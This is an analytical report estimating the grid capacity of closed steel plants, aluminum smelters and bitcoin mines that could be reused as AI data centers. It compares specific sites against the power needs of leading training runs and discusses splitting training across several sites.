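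A transformer beside the furnace limits how much power the arc can draw. NPTEL's *Module 2*, part of an Indian engineering course, gives a usual rating of 470 to 650 kilovolt-amperes per tonne of furnace capacity, or 59 to 81 MVA for a 125-tonne furnace. Modern furnaces can have much larger transformers. CMP, a research center for materials producers, told utilities to expect up to 150 MVA, and GE Vernova's *Arc Furnace Power Transformers* (2025) advertises units of up to 300 MVA.

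According to CMP, melting a ton of steel takes about 360 to 400 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or 0.40 to 0.44 MWh per tonne if those are US short tons.

### A plant that melts a million tonnes a year

Melting a million tonnes of steel a year at 0.4 MWh per tonne takes 400,000 MWh, an average of 46 MW. The plant also uses electricity to cast and roll the steel, clean the furnace gases, and run pumps and cranes. If that takes another 0.15 to 0.2 MWh per tonne, the whole plant averages 63 to 68 MW.

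The peak depends on how the crew runs the furnace. Suppose that the plant has one 125-tonne furnace, and that each batch takes 50 minutes with the arc on for 35 of them:

- Each batch needs 50 MWh, so the furnace averages 86 MW while the arc is on. It might reach 100 MW during the main melting period.
- A million tonnes is 8,000 batches, which take about 6,700 hours, or 76% of the year.
- If the other equipment runs during the same hours, it draws 22 to 30 MW.
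- The plant's peak is therefore about 110 to 130 MW.

An arc-furnace plant's average power draw is only 50 to 60% of its peak, even if the plant runs all night. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calls this ratio the load factor and puts it at about 0.5 for a typical business, because most businesses close at night.

A smelter making a million tonnes of aluminum a year would need 1,700 to 1,800 MW, about 27 times as much as the whole steel plant. The arc furnace only has to melt scrap metal, whereas a smelter must separate aluminum from the oxygen in alumina, which takes far more energy. A smelter making 250,000 tonnes a year uses enough electricity to melt about 10 million tonnes of steel.

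### Peak connection or average supply

A data center would inherit the steel plant's grid connection, which the utility sized for peak demand, but not enough electricity to make full use of it. A data center sized to a 120 MW connection would average 72 to 96 MW if it used 60 to 80% of that capacity, as Epoch AI estimates for AI data centers. The utility would have to supply up to 50% more energy than it sold to the steel plant.

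The equipment may also be unable to carry the old peak all day. Electrical losses heat lines and transformers in proportion to the square of the current, and the furnace gives them a chance to cool between batches. A steady load produces the same average heating as the furnace's cycle when

**Steady load = peak load × √(share of time at the peak)**

A furnace that draws 86 MW during 35 of every 50 minutes heats electrical equipment about as much as a steady load of 86 × √0.7, or 72 MW. The rest of the plant runs more steadily and brings the total to 90 to 100 MW. This calculation suits a large transformer, which takes hours to warm up. An overhead line heats up within minutes, so the utility would probably have sized it for something close to the full peak.

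If the utility allowed a generous margin, its equipment may be able to carry 120 MW indefinitely, but a developer would need to see the main substation's ratings to confirm this. The furnace's own transformer is useless to a data center because it supplies enormous currents at a few hundred volts. Hitachi Energy's *DC arc furnace transformers* describes such units as having an "extreme load cycle".

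Steel plants have one electrical advantage. An arc furnace's current fluctuates as the scrap shifts and collapses, so utilities generally connect these furnaces to strong parts of the grid, and many plants have equipment to steady the voltage. The power drawn by an AI training run also swings quickly, and some of that equipment might help manage those swings.

### Newport: 150 MVA, then 60

The Newport works stands beside the River Usk. It has two 125-tonne arc furnaces with a nominal capacity of 2 million tonnes a year, according to Global Energy Monitor's *GFG Liberty Steel Newport plant*. The current owner, Liberty Steel, mothballed them in 2023.

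An earlier owner disclosed the capacity of the plant's grid connection when it complained about the price. Mir Steel UK (2010) told the British energy regulator that it had cut its agreed capacity from 150 to 60 MVA to save money after the 2008 financial crisis. It expected to need the full 150 MVA again once it restarted the melt shop, where the furnaces are.

The extra 90 MVA looks like enough for one furnace at a time. By the course's rule, two furnaces of that size would have transformers totaling 118 to 162 MVA. Melting 2 million tonnes a year would take an average of 91 MW, so the extra capacity could not have supported that output even if the furnaces ran continuously. Estimating from the nominal tonnage would give a peak of 220 to 260 MW, well above the plant's actual connection.

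Mir Steel's letter also shows how a closed plant can lose capacity while its wires stay in place. Under the proposed charges, Mir Steel would have paid £563,000 a year to keep 60 MVA, up from £17,437, and over £1.2 million for 150 MVA. Such charges give a struggling steelmaker a good reason to give up capacity it isn't using. The cost would be small for a data center owner, since it is less than Anthropic's average yearly rent for one megawatt at Hawesville. But once a customer gives up capacity, the network company can promise it to someone else. There seems to be no public record of whether a later owner got the other 90 MVA back.

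The right to draw power through the wires from the power station next door was worth more than the wires themselves, which Mir Steel believed would cost less than £500,000 to replace.

### A gigawatt plan for the same site

Era4, a British data center company, wants to build a campus of up to 1 GW at Newport. It could hold up to 400,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips, according to ServerNews' *Era4 раскрыла подробности о гигаваттном ЦОД гиперскейл-уровня на месте бывшего металлургического завода* (2026). The full 1 GW is nearly seven times the power the steelworks had when it could run its melt shop, so most of the power supply would have to be new.

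Era4 says the electricity will come from various sources under long-term contracts. According to Baxtel's *Era4*, the company generally uses off-grid power to avoid grid constraints, but Newport is also in a government AI Growth Zone, which offers faster access to power. Era4 has not disclosed how much power the first phase, due in 2027, will have.

With 400,000 chips planned, one gigawatt leaves little spare power. It provides 2.5 kW per chip, or 1.9 kW of IT power at a PUE of 1.3. Each chip in a GB200 rack uses about 1.9 kW, and the newer Rubin chips probably need more.

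Era4 also has permission to build much less than it plans. *Backing for new data centre on steelworks site* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the company can redevelop "a corner" of the steelworks. It intends to put computing modules on the upper floor of a disused building, partly to keep them above floodwater. *Modular Data Center Proposed at South Wales Steel Site* (Oladimeji, 2026) describes a car park underneath.

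If Era4 could get the old 150 MVA, it would have at most 150 MW of gross power and about 115 MW of IT power, the minimum needed to complete a 300 MW run within Epoch AI's 8.6-month limit. But Liberty still runs a production facility on the site. If Liberty needs 60 MVA, Era4 would have about 69 MW of IT power left, and the run would take more than 14 months.

### Steelton: on offer, with no published connection

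In the summer of 2025, Cleveland-Cliffs pitched three idle mills to data center developers, including its mill in Steelton, Pennsylvania. The company's finance chief, Celso Goncalves, said the sites offered "access to power and water with the infrastructure already in place", Manufacturing Dive reports. He did not say how many megawatts they could supply. The company planned to close Steelton permanently in January 2026, according to SteelOrbis' *Cleveland-Cliffs Steelton plant to officially close early 2026* (2025).

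Cleveland-Cliffs lists a single 150-ton arc furnace at Steelton, or 136 tonnes if those are American tons. By the course's rule, a furnace that size would have a transformer of roughly 64 to 88 MVA, enough for about 49 to 68 MW of IT power. The rolling mill's share of the connection would add to this. A powerful modern transformer of 150 MVA would raise the furnace's share to 115 MW, but there is no public evidence that Steelton has one.

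At the price per megawatt that TeraWulf paid for Hawesville, a connection of 64 to 88 MW would be worth $40–55 million. That is a useful sum for a closed mill, but small compared with the billions of dollars that Goncalves thought the company's assets for sale could fetch. By July 2026, executives thought further asset sales were less likely because bids had been too low (De Lombaerde, 2026, *Cleveland-Cliffs Sees Much Stronger Second Half, More Growth Into ’27*).

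Another steelmaker might also want a site like this. In 2025 Cleveland-Cliffs signed a preliminary agreement with a foreign steel company, which Recycling Today thought could have changed the plans for Steelton. Kurtz (2026) argues in *Steel Is Back—and Infrastructure Is Deciding Where New Mills Locate* that new mills need more from local infrastructure than older ones did, and that fewer places can provide it.

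### Blast-furnace mills

Many of the "former steel mills" in data center announcements relied on blast furnaces rather than arc furnaces. A blast furnace makes iron from ore using coke, a fuel made from coal, and these mills often burn the waste gas to generate their own electricity. Even an enormous mill can therefore have a modest grid connection.

At Port Talbot, also in south Wales, Tata Steel is replacing its blast furnaces with an arc furnace. The site had made steel for decades, but Steel Market Update's *CRU* (2026) reports that National Grid has to build two substations and lay 2 km of underground cable to supply the new furnace. A data center of similar size would presumably have needed much the same work.

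Plans at other blast-furnace sites also depend on new power:

- Ravenscraig, in Scotland, closed in 1992. Its developer expects 550 MW of grid connections by 2030, according to ITPro's *Plans announced to resurrect former steelworks as a ‘green’ data center*. That would support about 420 MW of IT power, roughly a tenth of what EPRI's lowest forecast for 2030 implies.
- At a former McLouth Steel building in Michigan, a developer has proposed a 100 MW data center for answering users' requests, Hoodline (2026) reports. It isn't meant for training.
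- At the old AK Steel mill in eastern Kentucky, a developer wants to use the equivalent of more than 10% of the electricity the state produces in summer, Niemeyer (2026), in *Developer proposes hyperscale data center at former Eastern Kentucky steel mill*, reports. A closed mill is very unlikely to have a connection that large waiting.

Riverdale, in Illinois, which Cleveland-Cliffs offered alongside Steelton, belongs with these sites. It has a blast-furnace complex, not an arc furnace.

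### How large an arc-furnace plant can get

The new Port Talbot furnace will be able to make 3.2 million tonnes of steel a year, according to Tata Steel. Melting that much takes an average of 146 MW over the year. A 300 MVA transformer, the largest that GE Vernova advertises, could supply that energy if the arc ran at full power for roughly 50–60% of the year. One very large furnace might therefore have a grid connection that could support about 230 MW of IT power, which is too little for a 300 MW training run at full speed.

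A plant with more furnaces can draw more power. U.S. Steel's Big River works in Arkansas, among the largest arc-furnace plants in operation, has four and can make about 5.7 million tonnes a year. Scaling up the million-tonne example gives an average load of 360 to 390 MW at full output. The plant's grid connection must be larger, and could be 630 to 740 MW if all four furnaces sometimes peak together.

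Few steel plants are near that size. Parshall lists steel mills among the roughly fifty American industrial sites that average 150 MW or more, a level that an arc-furnace plant would reach by making about 2.2 to 2.4 million tonnes of steel a year. New construction will make little difference. American metals and minerals projects will together add only 1.2 GW of demand, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Metals & Minerals Projects to Add 1.2 GW of Power Demand*, which counts 107 plants under construction.

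The table uses a PUE of 1.3 and counts each MVA as one megawatt, which slightly favors the steel plants. Only the Newport connections are documented.

| Site or example | Gross power | IT power | Share of a 300 MW run | Share of the 2028 yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newport, reduced connection | 60 MW | 46 MW | 15% | 3–6% |
| Newport, with its melt shop | 150 MW | 115 MW | 38% | 7–15% |
| Steelton, furnace only | 64–88 MW | 49–68 MW | 16–23% | 3–9% |
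| Million-tonne plant, at its peak | 110–130 MW | 85–100 MW | 28–33% | 5–13% |
| One furnace with a 300 MVA transformer | 300 MW | 231 MW | 77% | 15–30% |
| Big River, at its average load | 360–390 MW | 275–300 MW | 92–100% | 18–39% |

A current leading run needs 390 MW of gross power. To supply that, a plant with the same load pattern as the example would have to make 3 to 3.5 million tonnes of steel a year. Stretching the run to 8.6 months would still require a plant that made about 1.2 to 1.4 million tonnes a year and kept its whole grid connection. Big River is large enough for the run at full speed, but it is still making steel. Even its highest estimated peak would support about 570 MW of IT power, less than the 770 MW at the low end of the 2028 forecast.

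## How many sites there are, and which could host a leading run

Nobody appears to count idle industrial grid connections. The closest substitutes are counts of aluminum smelters, bitcoin mines and large factories. These omit what an AI developer would want to know, but together they give an upper limit on the number of suitable sites.

### Smelters

The United States had about 30 aluminum smelters in 1980, 凤凰网 reports. S&P Global counts 25 in operation in 2000, and the Aluminum Association's *Powering Up American Aluminum* counts 24. Both count four operating now. Alcoa owns Warrick and Massena West, and Century owns Mt. Holly and Sebree.

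Other reports count five or six smelters. Those that count six include idle plants. *Aluminum*, the US Geological Survey's yearly summary of the industry (Merrill, 2026), lists six for 2025, but Hawesville and New Madrid were both shut all year. Five was correct until New Madrid stopped in January 2024.

So 20 or 21 smelters have stopped since 2000. Only three have a published figure for the power available today: Hawesville (482 MW), Rockdale (700 MW) and Massena East (172 MVA). All three already have a data center tenant or an agreed sale. Intalco is still connected to the grid, and New Madrid ran so recently that its lines are probably intact. At least three closed American smelters therefore have a usable connection, and probably five or more.

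USGS's *Aluminum* (2025) lists New Madrid's capacity as 263,000 tonnes a year, which implies a load of 450 to 480 MW. At a PUE of 1.3, that would support 346 to 370 MW of IT power, more than the 300 MW that a leading training run probably uses today.

The industry also has little idle capacity left, according to the official figures. American smelters could have made 1.31 million tonnes of aluminum in 2025 but made about 660,000. Making the other 650,000 tonnes would have taken 1,110 to 1,190 MW, slightly less than New Carlisle, the largest AI data center, probably needs at its peak. Hawesville and New Madrid account for about four-fifths of the unused capacity. The total excludes permanently closed plants such as Intalco.

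Future smelter closures would add little. The largest American smelter running at full capacity makes 220,000 tonnes a year, according to the Aluminum Association. If it closed and kept its whole grid connection, it could support 290 to 309 MW of IT power.

Merrill puts the world's smelter capacity at 79.7 million tonnes and 2025 production at 74 million. Running the unused capacity would take about 10 GW. Much of it may be single potlines at working smelters or plants that ran for only part of the year, so it doesn't amount to 10 GW of empty sites. About 70% of the unused capacity is in countries that the survey groups as "other".

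China's production and capacity are both 45 million tonnes, so any large idle smelters it has are probably plants that the official capacity figure no longer includes.

Very few smelters anywhere could match the largest AI site. Matching it would take 1,000 MW of IT power, or about 1,300 MW from the grid, enough to make 710,000 to 760,000 tonnes of aluminum a year. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives two operating smelters as examples, Maaden in Saudi Arabia at 1.2 GW and Aluminium Bahrain at 1.6 GW. The Bahrain figure is almost certainly too low, because it would mean the smelter uses less than 9 MWh per tonne, little more than half of what other smelters need.

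### Bitcoin mines and factories

In 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency, counted 137 American bitcoin mines with a combined 10,275 MW. The average is 75 MW per mine, or more if the total leaves out mines that did not disclose their power. An average mine could support about 58 MW of IT power, half of the 115 MW minimum for a slow 300 MW run, so most mines are too small.

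The total also limits the number of large mines. If every other mine had no power at all, the count could include at most:

| Power per mine | Greatest possible number |
|---|---|
| 150 MW | 68 |
| 400 MW | 25 |
| 1,000 MW | 10 |

The real numbers must be much lower, because the smaller mines use some of the 10,275 MW. The count is also nearly three years old. Since then Denton has become a data center, and ERCOT has approved another 830 MW at Helios.

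Some owners are trying to enlarge mines that would otherwise be too small. Vulcan Infrastructure and Power, the owner of a bitcoin mine on Seneca Lake in New York, has asked for 200 MW of additional grid power, Misdary reports. That would support about 154 MW of IT equipment. New York's environmental regulator would not say whether the state's pause on large data centers applies to the project.

For other industries, Parshall estimates that on the order of fifty American sites average 150 MW or more. The estimate covers working refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills, smelters and similar plants, but excludes data centers and crypto mines. It combines a list of named facilities with federal surveys of manufacturing, records of on-site generators and Geological Survey data.

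At a PUE of 1.3, 150 MW supports 115 MW of IT power, so if they closed, all fifty or so plants would be just large enough for a slow version of today's leading run. But about half rely on their own generators. The grid connection at one of those could be much smaller than the plant's load, as it is at Al Taweelah, and a buyer would have to take over the generators too.

### Fifteen sites compared

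The next table groups the sites by gross power, at levels that match the yardsticks. A 150 MW site could finish the 300 MW run in about 8.6 months, and a 400 MW site could finish it in the usual 100 days. A 1,000 MW site would reach the low end of the 2028 forecast.

"Slow" means the site is too small to finish the run in the usual time (100 days now, about 150 days in 2028) but could finish it within the 8.6-month limit. Finishing the low-end 2028 run within that limit takes about 450 MW of IT power. The results assume one developer gets all the IT power in the row, including power that is not yet available. A dash means the owner has published no figure.

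| Site | Former use | Energized MW | Approved MW, or old load | IT power, MW | Status | 300 MW run | Match largest site | Low-end 2028 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *1,000 MW or more* | | | | | | | | |
| Helios, Texas | Mine | about 200 | 1,630 | 1,070–1,250 | Half leased, 133 MW of IT power delivered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corsicana, Texas | Mine | about 400 | 1,000 | 770–910 | Leased, due during 2028 | Yes | No | Yes |
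| *400 to 1,000 MW* | | | | | | | | |
| Mozal, Mozambique | Smelter | — | 950 (old load) | 730 | Curtailed, for sale | Yes | No | Slow |
| Rockdale, Texas | Smelter, then mine | up to 700 | 700 | 538 | Partly leased | Yes | No | Slow |
| Alba lines 1–3, Bahrain | Smelter | — | 520–555 (old load) | 400–430 | Curtailed | Yes | No | No |
| Alcoa, Tennessee | Smelter | — | 498–532 (old load) | 383–409 | For sale | Yes | No | No |
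| Lake Mariner, New York | Coal plant, then mine | about 500 | about 500 | 438 | Leased, due March 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| Intalco, Washington | Smelter | — | 478–510 (old load) | 367–392 | AltaGas has development rights | Yes | No | No |
| Hawesville, Kentucky | Smelter | 482 | 482 | 401 | Leased, due early 2028 | Yes | No | No |
| New Madrid, Missouri | Smelter | — | 450–480 (old load) | 346–370 | Idle | Yes | No | No |
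| Massena East, New York | Smelter, then mine | 172 | 435 (planned) | 307 | Sale agreed, state permits paused | Yes | No | No |
| *150 to 400 MW* | | | | | | | | |
| Denton, Texas | Mine | about 340 | about 340 | 262 | Running | Slow | No | No |
| Slovalco, Slovakia | Smelter | — | 300–320 (old load) | 230–245 | Stopped 2022 | Slow | No | No |
| Newport, Wales | Steel plant | — | 60–150 | 46–115 | Reuse planned | Slow at best | No | No |
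| *Under 150 MW* | | | | | | | | |
| Steelton, Pennsylvania | Steel plant | — | 64–88 (furnace only) | 49–68 | On offer in 2025 | No | No | No |

The table leaves out smelters that their owners are restarting, such as Al Taweelah, and plants that are still working, such as Tomago and Big River. It also omits Sweetwater, which has 2,000 MW on paper but was never a mine or a factory.

On paper, 11 of the 15 sites could power a current leading run at full speed. Only Helios and Corsicana reach the low end of the 2028 forecast, and only Helios would match today's largest AI data center. Both sites depend on power that no bitcoin mine ever used, so they are more like new developments than idled sites.

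### How the count changes

Each row below shows how many sites have enough IT power at each of three PUE values, and then how many remain after excluding those with an AI tenant or buyer.

| IT power needed | PUE 1.2 | PUE 1.3 | PUE 1.4 | No AI tenant or buyer, PUE 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 MW, slow version of a current run | 14 | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| 300 MW, current run at full speed | 11 | 11 | 11 | 5 |
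| 770 MW, low end for 2028 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 MW, largest site now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,540 MW, high end for 2028 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PUE makes no difference to the 300 MW row because none of these sites has between 360 and 420 MW of gross power. It matters more for 2028, where Corsicana is exactly at the threshold at a PUE of 1.3 and Mozal would pass at 1.2.

The size of the current run, plausibly 150 to 500 MW of IT power, matters far more than PUE. At 150 MW, 13 of the sites could host it at full speed. At 500 MW, only Helios, Corsicana, Mozal and Rockdale could, and Rockdale only if all its capacity went to one developer.

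Most of the best sites are already leased. The five large sites with no AI tenant or buyer are Mozal, Alba's idle lines, Tennessee, Intalco and New Madrid, and none has a documented power supply that a data center could use.

The second half of Helios is the best vacant block. Its approved power could support about 550 to 640 MW of IT equipment, but it would probably not open until around 2029. Rockdale has 297 MW unleased, which is almost exactly enough for a current run unless AMD expands into it.

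A stricter test is how much power one developer has under a signed lease at a single site. Four sites pass 300 MW: Hawesville, Lake Mariner, Helios and Corsicana. Rockdale no longer qualifies because its largest tenant gets only 191 MW. None of the four sites has yet delivered 300 MW under its lease. The largest former mine or smelter now running AI is Denton, with 262 MW, so no site in the table can host a 300 MW run at full speed today.

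Epoch AI lists four data centers built for AI that should each have more than 1,600 MW of IT power by the end of 2028: Fairwater in Wisconsin, New Carlisle, OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico, and Hyperion. All four would exceed the high end of the 2028 forecast, which none of the 15 sites reaches.

### What the sites share, and where they differ

Seven of the 15 sites have between 435 and 555 MW of gross power, slightly more than a leading training run needs at the end of 2026. Most of the seven are smelters that made roughly 250,000 to 300,000 tonnes a year, a common size for the larger American plants.

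That match won't last. At EPRI's growth rates of 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year, a 300 MW run would grow to 400 MW in three to four months. Judging by Hawesville and Denton, buying and converting a site takes 20 months to two years. A site bought today and opened two years later would need about 1,450 to 2,500 MW of IT power to host a leading run at full speed, so even Helios would be too small.

The gap between a plant's closure and the site's reuse has often been much longer than the conversion itself. Rockdale went 18 years between its last aluminum and its first AI tenant. The gap will be about five years at Hawesville and perhaps 15 at Massena East. For most of that time there was little demand for the grid connections, and some owners demolished their plants and cleared the land.

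Sites with working connections now go quickly. Anthropic leased Hawesville five months after TeraWulf bought it. TeraWulf's strategy chief, Kerri Langlais, told Bloomberg that sites with existing electrical equipment and power available soon are becoming scarce, according to 凤凰网. TeraWulf benefits if tenants believe that, but the table does show a shortage of large vacant sites.

The biggest difference between the sites is who controls the electricity. Riot and Galaxy have approved connections that they can offer to tenants. Someone who buys New Madrid or Mozal gets the land and equipment but still has to persuade a utility to supply hundreds of megawatts. Alba has its own power stations, but the rest of the smelter uses their output. A steel plant like Steelton would be too small even with a firm contract for all its old power.

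### Sharing one run among several sites

A developer might not need one large site. In October 2025, Epoch AI examined whether several smaller data centers could together train a model using 10 GW. Its example has 23 sites, each beside an American gas power plant with roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare. A 4,800 km ring of fiber-optic cable would connect the sites.

The method is called data parallelism. Every site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of each batch of training data, with larger sites taking larger parts. Each site then calculates how its data would change the model's parameters. The sites combine their results, make the same update to every copy and move on to the next batch.

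The difficulty is that the sites have to exchange an enormous amount of data after every batch. The example uses a model with 72 trillion parameters, far larger than any whose details are public, and 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of training data:

- At 1.1 billion tokens per batch, training takes about 1.8 million updates.
- To finish in 100 days, the sites have about 4.8 seconds for each update.
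- If the exchange may add at most 5% to the run, it has to take less than about 250 milliseconds.
- A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring.
- Each link has to carry about 1.15 petabits (1.15 million billion bits) per update. At 6 petabits a second, that takes about 190 milliseconds.

The exchange therefore fits, and lengthens a 100-day run by at most five days. The delay could be shorter, because sites can send some results while still calculating others.

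Six petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, but it is surprisingly cheap compared with the data centers:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Installing 4,800 km of fiber | $290 million |
| Network switches | $120 million |
| Building the data centers | about $90 billion |
| Server racks | about $150 billion |

The network adds less than 1% to construction costs. That figure is a calculated estimate, and nobody has publicly reported a run on this scale. On a smaller scale, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

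The same method could make former industrial sites much more useful. The lab that leased Rockdale and Corsicana, about 160 km apart, will have roughly 1,100 MW of IT power across the two sites. At Epoch AI's prices, linking them at 6 petabits a second would cost about $20 million, while the lab's building at Rockdale alone will cost over $2 billion.

If that lab is Anthropic, as Bloomberg reported for Rockdale, its leases at Rockdale, Corsicana, Hawesville and Lake Mariner add up to about 1,880 MW, or 1,740 MW if Corsicana can support only 770 MW. Either total exceeds the high end of the 2028 forecast. A ring joining the four sites in straight lines would be roughly 4,300 km long and cost about $300 million.

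Anthropic would still have to wait for Corsicana. Different chips could also be a problem. Lake Mariner probably uses Google's, and a run split between several kinds of chip would be harder to program and synchronize. There is no public sign that Anthropic plans such a run.

Sharing a training run between sites also adds links that can fail, and the software has to coordinate distant sites. The developer needs permits from many local governments for the buildings and cables. A new training method that needs more communication might work only within one campus.

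However, utilities may prefer several medium-sized customers to one very large one, because each is easier to replace if it leaves. Requests for more than 200 MW can take over 55 months to get through the grid connection process, according to Epoch AI, so an existing connection of any useful size is attractive. A growing part of training consists of generating data and letting the model practice tasks, which is easier to spread across sites than the work in the example.

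Epoch AI expects developers to secure the largest single sites they can and to link distant ones only when they have no better option. For runs above 10 GW, it thinks they will prefer several sites, each supplying hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts. Construction so far fits that view, since the largest planned campuses are each several times the size of Hawesville.

Splitting a training run across sites doesn't make every small site useful, because the sites need dedicated fiber. An ordinary business internet connection is fast enough only for a model of up to about 560 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Newer methods exchange data less often, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* describes frontier-scale training over the internet as technically feasible. But it says the groups training this way are unlikely to gather enough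 computing power for a frontier model this decade.

Sharing a run among campuses makes the count of sites less reassuring for anyone monitoring large training runs. An inspector could no longer rule out a 400 MW campus because the leading run needs 1,500 MW, and would also have to know which other campuses it exchanges data with.

Even together, though, the idled sites have less power than the largest runs forecasters expect would need. The 15 in the table total about 8.6 GW gross, counting everything their owners have approved, planned or once used. That is less than the 10 GW in the example, and about half of the 16 GW at the top of EPRI's forecast for 2030.
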